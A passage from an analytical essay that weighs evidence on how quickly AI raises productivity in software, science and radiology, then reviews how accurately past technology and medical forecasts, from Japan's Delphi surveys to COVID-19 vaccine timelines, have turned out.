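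In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of the economic argument but thought AI's dangers were far from normal. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they had never based their argument about misuse on slow diffusion, since an attacker can do harm without reorganising an institution. But regulators, insurers and hospitals all have to act before most patients benefit from a cure.

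In the keynote, Narayanan also said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. The *AI 2027* scenario predicts such a discontinuity, so its supporters can accept every study of slow adoption so far. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

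In his World Bank conference slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches a type of evidence to each stage of AI's development and adoption. Benchmarks measure what models can do, uplift studies measure whether products help, surveys measure early use, and economic statistics measure whether organisations have adapted. Time horizons are evidence only about what models can do.

### METR's trials of programmers

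Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from their own to-do lists. Most tasks were an hour or two long. METR chose at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task, so it could compare each person's work with and without AI.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
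|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% interval 2% to 39% more) |

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and tidying what it wrote. They also knew their projects so well that they needed less help than a newcomer would.

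Their mistake about their own speed matters at least as much as the slowdown. They believed afterwards that AI had let them work 1.25 times as fast as normal, but they had worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so their estimate was about 50% too high. Forecasters who use staff surveys to estimate uplift, including the Anthropic survey that gave 4x, have to allow for errors like this.

METR (2026) reported a follow-up in February with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2x, and new ones took 4% less, or about 1.04x. The confidence intervals run from 0.92x to 1.6x for the returning group and from 0.92x to 1.2x for the new group, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

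METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

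A trial can miss a large gain if it leaves out a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI is no help, plus one 20-hour job that AI cuts to two hours. The work takes 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a speed-up of 1.9x. If the programmer leaves out the long job, the trial measures no speed-up. But without AI, the programmer might never have spent 20 hours on that job, in which case counting all 18 hours as saved overstates the gain.

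METR found that only a minority of programmers and tasks were affected, which limits the error, but it calls the results very weak evidence about the size of the gain. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall speed-up at 6%. Allowing for missing tasks and programmers, with values deliberately chosen to favour high speed-ups, raises the estimate to about 20%.

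Because of these problems, METR is also trying other methods. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced. The two can differ widely. Somebody who uses AI to build a chart tool in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast, but the extra value may be small if they would otherwise have skipped the tool. METR calls surveys useful but flawed, and says the main flaw is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

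### More code than finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) measured output instead of time. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and developers later reversed no larger a share of them than before. This is better evidence than a survey, but a target of twice as many changes also gives people a reason to split one change into two. Another difficulty is that colleagues have to review twice as many changes.

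Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase, programmers do about twice as much coding per release as before. Some of the extra code may be unnecessary or come from abandoned experiments, and some may be useful work that had not yet been tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain results like these with what they call the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". In Mounk's interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that roughly a third of a software engineer's work is deciding what to build, a third is writing and fixing code, and a third is checking the result, installing it and taking responsibility for it. If AI made the middle third instant and changed nothing else, output could rise by at most 50%. The 30% rise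 in releases is within that limit.

The limit depends heavily on the share of time programmers spend coding. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cites a 2019 paper in which that share ranged from 9% to 61% across different studies. With those shares, the maximum gain would be between 1.1 and 2.6 times. The calculation also assumes that AI can't help with the other two layers, which is the main point optimists dispute.

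The same essay cites work by Federal Reserve economists showing that the number of software engineers in the United States is still rising, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. If that continued for a decade, there would be about a quarter fewer of these jobs than otherwise, which would be a large but gradual change.

Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. New York State asks companies to declare whether AI caused their mass layoffs, and by late May 2026 only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies mostly respond to AI by hiring fewer people, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, and the form doesn't cover hiring.

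The measured effects across the wider economy were even smaller at the start of the year. According to Deccan Herald's *AI adoption*, 80% of firms in a large survey reported that AI had not changed their productivity or employment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference that the spread of AI felt "surprisingly slow" given what was possible.

### What scientists say about their time

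How scientists use AI bears more directly on medicine. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), by Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week, which in a 45-hour week would be a speed-up of about 1.2x. If they overestimate as much as METR's programmers did, AI may be saving them no time. Google also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells AI tools to scientists.

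The answers about backlogs are more informative, because people can notice a growing pile of untested ideas more easily than they can estimate the time they saved. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to testing and checking as AI makes the early stages of research easier.

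A longer backlog of ideas can help a laboratory. One that can test ten ideas a year does better with a hundred to choose from than with twenty, but only if it can tell which ones are promising. The gain therefore depends, as in drug development, on whether AI can predict the results of experiments.

### Radiology

People have been predicting the end of radiology as a job for a decade. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists in five years, according to the version of the speech quoted in Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?* Hinton added that it might take ten years, a period that ended in late 2026.

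He was largely right about AI's ability to read certain images. The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. From 2021, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual method or to screening with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10.

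With AI, the clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms hardly changed. But the extra detections could include slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anybody, so the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. In January 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI screening was no worse, but the 12% difference could still be due to chance.

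AI has helped less when radiologists use it as an adviser. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of them, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of that study, later wrote an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol, one of the sceptics about AI cures. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Rajpurkar's view that radiologists are "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and Topol want hospitals to give AI and radiologists separate tasks. The Swedish clinics did something close to this when they used AI to decide how many people should read a scan.

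Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. American hospitals offered 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record, according to Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. Radiologists' average pay had reached about $520,000. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated a shortage of 29% of the staff needed and forecast 39% by 2029. If American hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, they would now have roughly 5,000 fewer radiologists, assuming about 1,000 new ones a year and five years of training.

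Several things kept the job alive while the software improved:

- Radiologists do much more than read scans. A study of three Canadian hospitals, published in 2013, found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on supervising scans, performing procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. Even instant image reading would let somebody with that mix of work do only about 1.6 times as much.
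- Most approved tools look for one thing, such as a bleed in the brain or a lump in the breast. A radiologist reading a chest scan has to notice anything that might be wrong with the patient.
- A model that does well at one hospital may do worse at another with different scanners or sicker patients.
- Somebody has to be responsible for a mistake. European authorities certified a system in 2022 that can report healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist, but such permission is still unusual.
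- Doctors ordered more scans. If each radiologist handles 20% more scans but doctors order 25% more, hospitals need 4% more radiologists.

In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Swedish result supports him on image analysis. But growing demand has so far outweighed the time that AI saves, and hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if AI took over much more than reading images.

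### What newer AI might change

Optimists reply that nearly all of this evidence is old. The programmers in METR's first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizons were a small fraction of those of today's best models. The results also moved in the direction optimists would expect. Programmers in the first trial were 19% slower with AI in early 2025, and the ten who also took part in the second were about 18% quicker with it within a year.

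The delay is worse in medicine. The Swedish researchers began recruiting in April 2021 and reported their last main result almost five years later. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), a tool may no longer exist in the same form by the time a traditional trial of it finishes, so trial results will usually understate what the latest AI can do. They are a better guide to how long hospitals take to change their routines, which depends little on how old the software is.

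People have also taken up chatbots faster than factories took up electric motors. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, and OpenAI put its total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That share has surely grown since then. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that starting to use an app is an early stage of adoption, and that reorganising a company around it takes much longer.

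The optimists' strongest point is about agents that finish whole jobs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026 to expect rapid change. In introducing the speech (the text is in *Import AI 477*), he wrote that AI was beginning to work at the frontier of science, sometimes by itself. Yascha Mounk, the political scientist who interviewed Narayanan, raised a related objection. He suggested that existing companies may struggle to let AI make decisions and deliver work, but new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with his critics.

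One widely reported example gives some support to both sides. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Simple operating systems are also a common student project, so the agents might have relied on published examples. The researchers still accepted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

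The evidence on AI research itself is changing quickly. In an August 2026 essay that their *At a glance* lists among their most important, Narayanan and Kapoor argued from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Three months later, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Both can be true, since agents can speed up research a great deal while people still choose its direction. If agents take over those choices too, Narayanan's "unless and until" condition may be met first inside AI companies, which can change their own routines without asking a regulator or an insurer.

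## How past technology forecasts have scored overall

A few researchers have graded every item they could on whole lists of past technology forecasts, whereas people who quote old forecasts usually pick famous successes or failures. Between 10% and 89% of the graded forecasts were right, depending on the list and the grading rule.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. In these *Delphi surveys*, experts estimate when each of several hundred developments will happen, see how the whole group answered, and may then revise their answers. The median year becomes the forecast. The ninth survey covered 832 topics and was answered by 2,900 experts, according to *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) from NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys. Almost half of the experts worked at universities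 and 29% at companies, and about two-thirds were 50 or older.

Expert panels later grade each topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions* (Yokoo, 2011) reported that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had been at least partly realised. The panels did not check whether topics came true on time, because it is often hard to say which year something happened. A topic forecast for 1987 that came true in 2005 therefore counts as a success.

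A partial success can mean that only some of the forecast came true, or that it came true on one reading but not another. The split between full and partial successes matters a lot in the grades that panels gave roughly 20 years after each survey, reported in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
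|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The 1992 survey scores 68% if partial successes count in full, 39% if they count as half, and 10% if they don't count.

The fall from 28% to 10% doesn't show whether the experts became less accurate, because the topics also changed. The experts expected 24% of the topics in the first survey to happen fairly soon, but only 2% in the fifth, and topics expected early come true more often. Later surveys also asked more often whether a technology would be in widespread use, which depends on society as well as engineering, and panels often grade such topics as partly realised. Every survey also included some topics that the experts didn't expect within 20 years, so grading them after 20 years was harsh.

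The same institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) covered 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s and early 2000s, and again found about 70% realised at least in part. The list included 147 topics from the 1992 survey that earlier panels had marked as unrealised, which made a high total harder to reach.

Yokoo found that forecasts in health, medicine and the life sciences scored high when partial successes counted, and that information technology had a high share of full successes. Forecasts for transport and energy did badly.

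The panels also recorded why topics had failed:

- In medicine and health care, they gave technical problems as a reason for more than 75% of the failures in all five surveys. A vaccine against HIV, forecast for 2003, is one example.
- In transport, energy, construction and space, cost was often a reason as well.
- In communications, a different technology had often done the job instead. In the 1987 and 1992 surveys this explained about 30% of the failures.

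The medical result partly supports the optimists, because it suggests that missing knowledge held medicine back more than cost or public resistance did. But "technical problems" also covers treatments that seemed sound until researchers tried them in patients, so the label doesn't show whether better thinking or more trials would have helped.

Optimists can also point to developments that came earlier than forecast. In 1992, the experts expected 46 life-science developments to come after 2010, and panels judged that 29 of these had happened, at least in part, by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two developments came early. Yokoo warns against assuming that anything in the life sciences must take a long time. However, all 13 developments that came more than five years early, nine of them in medicine or the life sciences, were only partial successes. One was practical gene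 therapy for many inherited diseases, though European regulators did not approve a gene therapy for any such disease until 2012.

Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, objects to counting successes because the surveys are meant to influence what happens. Japanese ministries used the first survey to encourage companies to bet on the fax machine, which helped that forecast come true. If a government reads a forecast and decides to drop the technology, the survey has been useful but its score falls. Forecasts by the heads of AI companies are also hard to score, because they help raise the money that could make them true.

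### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, asked eight technology experts to grade the list on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). An item counted as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better.

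About 45% of the items passed. The experts gave high marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the lowest marks to long periods of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in the 100 innovations their book listed as "very likely". They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims on this list. That could mean they expected 90% of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought 90% were good bets. But they described a second list of "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and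 83%, so the "very likely" items should all have been above 83%.

If Kahn and Wiener had given each of the 100 items a 90% probability, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each one 50%.

The forecasts did much better on computers and communications, where about 80% were right, than in every other field, where the figure was below about 50%. Albright thought this was because the cost of computing was already falling steadily in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. *The future is not what it used to be*, by the economist Kay (1998), makes a similar point about the Hudson Institute's forecasts. Somebody who extended the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and drugs, and underestimated it only in electronics.

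### Military forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest scores. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army graded the forecasts. A forecast was right if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. Graders could also give part marks.

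The results depend on which of three measures is used:

- The average mark was 0.76.
- 81% of the forecasts got at least half marks.
- 89% pointed to a line of research that had made progress and was still active, whether or not the system existed.

The third measure is very generous, because a technology can stay promising for decades without ever working. The choice of forecasts also raised scores on the other two measures. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, and some that remained were modest, such as the forecast that mortar rounds would be precision guided. They did not count important technologies the forecasters had missed, which they call a serious limitation. They also made the forecasters look more confident than they were by removing caveats, so that "X might be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available".

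The graders worked in the same field as the forecasters, and both authors held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which benefits if people believe that long-term research planning works. Graders with no stake in the field might have been stricter, though these ties are not evidence of bias. The two authors repeated the claim of 76% accuracy or better in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies* (Kott and Perconti, 2025).

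Forecasts about information technology scored best, as in the 1967 list. Those about sensing, communications, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The difference is too large to be due to luck, though the information forecasts may have been easier.

### Right event, wrong date

A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual concentration was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 in about 2005. A grader would call the forecast wrong if judging it by the deadline, but very good if judging it by the trend.

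Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a rule between these two, counting a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. The carbon dioxide forecast passes because it looked 28 years ahead, which allows an error of about eight years either way.

Open Philanthropy commissioned the study, which drew on 16 documents, including reports by the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. Researchers could check 435 forecasts, and 152 (35%) passed. Mullins estimated that random guesses would have passed 21% of the time.

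Japan's 70% and this 35% are both fair results under their own rules. The invented list below shows how much the rules alone can change a score. In it, a forecaster makes six predictions in 1990 for 2010, and graders check them in 2020. Under the 30% rule, an event must happen in full between 2004 and 2016 to count.

| Prediction | What happened | 30% rule | Japanese rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket translators go on sale | On sale in 2009 | Right | Right |
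| Most hospitals keep records on computers | Happened in 2014 | Right | Right |
| Solar panels supply a tenth of electricity | Happened in 2019 | Wrong | Right |
| Trains run without drivers | On a few lines | Wrong | Right |
| A blood test finds most cancers early | It finds a few types | Wrong | Right |
| Robots do most of the housework | Nothing close | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Score** | | **33%** | **83%** |

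Under a strict 2010 deadline, only the prediction about translators would pass, for a score of 17%. If the graders dropped the "most of the housework" prediction as too vague to judge, the score under the Japanese rule would be 100%.

### Whether anyone can judge long-range forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked to studies of past forecasts to learn how far Open Philanthropy should trust forecasts of ten years or more, but concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. One problem is vague wording. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Another from that year was that there would be a central data store with "wide access", which could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether that means thousands of users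 or billions.

Even a precise forecast may be hard to check if nobody kept the right records. Mullins had 761 usable forecasts and could check only 57% of them in the time available. Forecasts that can be checked are probably about things governments measure, like population, so they may not represent the rest.

The bigger problem is that the forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and nobody recorded how hard their forecasts were. A score of 76% is impressive if informed people at the time would have expected 30% of the forecasts to come true, but poor if they would have expected 90%. Muehlhauser would like to compare each list with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data, but these comparisons rarely exist. He also finds the random-guess baseline in Mullins' study unconvincing.

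That study's statistical test doesn't support its claim that every method beat guessing. The test could show that a method was worse than guessing, but passing it doesn't show that the method was better. Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded about 17% of the time, compared with 21% for guesses.

Forecasts that extended a measured trend did best, at 48%. This is only weak evidence that extrapolating METR's time horizons works better than surveying experts. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, and most of the trend forecasts concerned space technology and the growth of cities, so the scores reflect the few documents involved at least as much as the methods.

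### Early or late, near or far

Mullins and Fye (2013), an earlier study of technology forecasts, both found that forecasters were as likely to name too late a year as too early. But an error in years can be measured only if the event has happened. In Mullins' main analysis, 187 of the 423 forecasts had no such error because the event hadn't happened. Many of those forecasts named too early a year, assuming the event ever happens, so the full list probably leans towards optimism, which fits the common belief that forecasters are too optimistic.

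Forecasters also underestimate some technologies. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, found that some factory technologies of the 1980s fell short of forecasts, while the internet spread much faster in the 1990s than forecasters had expected.

Evidence is mixed on whether forecasts that look further ahead succeed less often. Fye found that forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38% to 39% of the time and longer ones only 14%. Mullins found almost no difference, with success rates of 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer. Both used the 30% rule, which allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a 30-year forecast to miss by nine, so equal scores mean that the longer forecasts missed by more years.

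Fye also found that expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, while quantitative methods were better at predicting the date. If that holds generally, an expert's claim that AI will one day cure a disease deserves more trust than the year the expert gives for it.

### Whether to discount bold forecasts

Kahn and Wiener's record suggests a simple correction, which is to halve the probability whenever somebody calls a list of innovations very likely. This would have helped them in most fields but hurt them in computing. Suppose they gave every item 90%, and that 80% of the computing items and 40% of the others came true:

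| | Brier score at 90% | Brier score at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and communications | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Other fields | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The discount halves the error in the other fields but makes the computing forecasts much less accurate. Forecasters need a separate discount for each field, and the 1967 list justifies a large one for medicine and a small one for computing. Japan's record makes the case for a large medical discount less clear, because medical topics did well there when partial successes counted. But counting partial successes is a poor way to judge the claim that cancer will be a relic of the past.

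Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change, and experts did little better than non-experts.

These studies also can't show how much more to doubt a forecast for being bold, because none of them measured boldness. Most of the forecasts they graded were about single inventions or statistics such as population. Few were as broad as Amodei's, so the studies provide little data for calculating a base rate for his.

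## How past forecasts of medical progress have fared

Some broad medical forecasts have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Politicians and scientists expected too much too soon from cancer research in the 1970s, AIDS research in the 1980s and genetics in the 2000s. In 2020, most forecasters thought COVID-19 vaccines would take longer than they did, and demographers have repeatedly set limits on life expectancy that were later exceeded. Later accounts often exaggerate the old promises, so a fair assessment of them has to rely on the original wording.

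### Cancer by 1976

In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer bought a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer". It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy and past president of the American Cancer Society: "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber thought the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon. The committee suggested conquering cancer by America's 200th birthday in 1976. It imagined cancer becoming as rare as smallpox and polio, which were already "almost nonexistent" in the country. That is close to what Amodei means by "relics of the past".

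The committee's own figures gave less reason for hope. Drugs could cure four of about 200 types of cancer and cause temporary remission in 17 others, but they had little effect on the remaining 90% or so.

In the summer of 1970, both houses of Congress unanimously resolved that the conquest of cancer was "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976" (Rettig 1977, *Cancer Crusade*). Senator Ralph Yarborough, who set up a panel to advise on the campaign, remembered researchers testifying years earlier that a billion dollars a year would reveal the cause and cure within a decade. Most medical scientists opposed the law that eventually followed, but Rettig found that none of them publicly called the 1976 date preposterous. The resolution had no legal force, so politicians risked nothing by supporting it and nobody was held accountable for it.

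President Nixon gave no date for a cancer cure when he signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971, and said he did not want to "raise false hopes", according to the transcript in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK leaders attended President Nixon's signing ceremony for the National Cancer Act*. The following year, in his *Remarks to a National Cancer Conference in Los Angeles, California*, he called medical research "a notoriously uncertain enterprise". Many people now believe that he promised a cure in five years. Thirty years after the act, an interviewer for the National Cancer Institute's *Hope and Promise Are Becoming More Real!* told one of the institute's senior scientists that this had been the act's goal. The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* more accurately attributes the promise of a cure by 1976 to the act's most optimistic supporters.

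The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled between 1971 and 1977, but the age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. By 2022 it had fallen 34% from that peak, largely because fewer people smoked, but also because of earlier detection and better treatment. The 2022 rate was somewhat less than 30% below the 1971 level, whereas Amodei's essay predicts a cut of at least 95%.

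Farber was right about some cancers. Doctors now cure about nine in ten children with the most common childhood leukaemia and most men with testicular cancer, even after it has spread. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* also credits the act with funding discoveries in basic biology that led to new treatments decades later.

The Nixon Foundation cites a more favourable measure, a rise in five-year survival from 50% to 66% between 1975 and 2000. But a patient who dies at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if diagnosed at 64 but not if diagnosed at 67. The death rate in 2000 was about the same as in 1975. Some of the gain was real, but earlier diagnosis and the discovery of more slow-growing tumours probably account for much of it.

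### An AIDS vaccine ready for testing in two years

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. "We hope to have such a vaccine ready for testing in approximately two years," she said. She was talking about the start of trials, though people often remember her statement as a promise of a vaccine by 1986. The first American trial of an HIV vaccine in people began in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped. She also expected a blood test for the virus within about six months, and the FDA licensed one after ten months.

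The hope that people took from her words was much further off, since more than 40 years later no HIV vaccine works well enough to use. The immune system almost never clears HIV by itself, so researchers had no natural recovery to imitate. The virus also mutates quickly and inserts its genes into the patient's cells soon after infection. The best result came from a trial in Thailand, reported in 2009, with about 16,000 volunteers. Over more than three years, 51 vaccinated people and 74 people on placebo caught the virus, a reduction of 31%. Researchers stopped a South African trial of a similar vaccine in 2020 because it wasn't working.

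AIDS drugs came sooner and did far more. The FDA approved the first one, AZT, in March 1987, just under three years after Heckler spoke. Doctors began widely using three-drug combinations in 1996, and American AIDS deaths fell by 47% the next year. Drug developers had the advantage that they could measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood and see within weeks whether a drug was working.

In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young African women who received lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, caught HIV. The drug does much of what people wanted from a vaccine, although its protection wears off without further injections. A 1984 forecast of an HIV vaccine would still be wrong, but a forecast of an injection that prevents HIV would have come true after 40 years.

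### What people expected from the human genome

When President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome on 26 June 2000, he said that doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer by attacking their genetic roots. He also thought it conceivable that "our children's children will know the term cancer only as a constellation of stars". It is too early to judge that second claim, because many of those grandchildren are still children or haven't been born.

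In 2000 Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, expected genetic diagnosis of diseases within ten years and treatments perhaps five years after that. In a 2001 article with the geneticist Victor McKusick, he predicted that by 2010 there would be tests for a person's risk of up to a dozen common conditions. He also expected that by 2020 there would be drugs designed from genetic knowledge for diabetes, Alzheimer's and high blood pressure.

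Companies did sell such tests by 2010, but most people learned little from them, because common diseases usually depend on hundreds or thousands of genetic differences, each with a tiny effect. Collins wrote in 2010 that the consequences for everyday medicine had so far been modest. The drugs he expected for those three diseases had mostly not arrived by 2020.

His timing was good where one gene has a large effect. In 2003 researchers found that some French families with very high cholesterol had mutations in a gene called *PCSK9*, and in 2015 the FDA approved two drugs that block the protein the gene makes. Genetics has also helped companies choose what to work on. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drug programmes supported by genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval. Gains like that build up slowly across the industry, so people looking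 for cures can easily miss them.

### COVID-19 vaccines: the forecasts

In 2020 several groups asked experts or experienced forecasters when a vaccine would arrive.

| Forecast made | Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020, Good Judgment | Enough doses for 25 million people distributed in the US | 9% by March 2021, 34% by September 2021 | February 2021 |
| June 2020, 28 vaccine experts | Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | March 2021 (soonest December 2020, latest July 2021) | November 2020 |
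| June 2020, same experts | Vaccine available to people at highest risk in the US or Canada | March or April 2021 (soonest February, latest December) | December 2020 |
| June 2020, same experts | Vaccine available to the general public there | September or October 2021 (soonest June 2021, latest July 2022) | April 2021 in the US |
| June 2020, pooled experts and forecasters | First approval in the US or EU, including emergency use | May 2021 | December 2020 |
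| October 2020, Center for Global Development | Approval by a strict regulator, excluding emergency use | Under 2% in 2020, 50% by the end of April 2021 | December 2020 |

A McGill University team led by the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman surveyed the 28 experts. They had a median of 25 years' experience with vaccines, and 20 of them worked in Canada (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020, *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*). The table shows the group's median dates, as listed in McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* (2020). Each of the three milestones came before the experts' median "soonest" date for it. The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit. Most of them thought US officials were too optimistic in promising a vaccine for early 2021.

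*COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan et al., 2020), published by the Center for Global Development, used interviews with 16 experts and data on the vaccines in development to model when one would be approved. Jack Scannell, who named Eroom's law, was a co-author. The simulations gave a 50% chance of approval by the end of April 2021 and 85% by the end of that year. The forecast excluded emergency authorisations, which is how Americans got their first doses, but included full approvals with conditions attached. The European Union granted one on 21 December 2020, within three months of the forecast. The model had put the chance of approval that early below 2%.

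The model also overestimated how long manufacturing would take. McDonnell and colleagues expected companies to need until late 2021 or early 2022 to make enough doses for the world's 50 million medical staff. By early February 2021 people had received more than 100 million doses, enough for two per medical worker, though many went to other people.

Good Judgment, a company co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, employs *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Bloomberg Businessweek (2020) reported their Covid-19 vaccine forecasts as of 25 May. A week earlier, the superforecasters had thought it slightly more likely than not that distributing enough doses for 25 million Americans would take until April 2022 or later.

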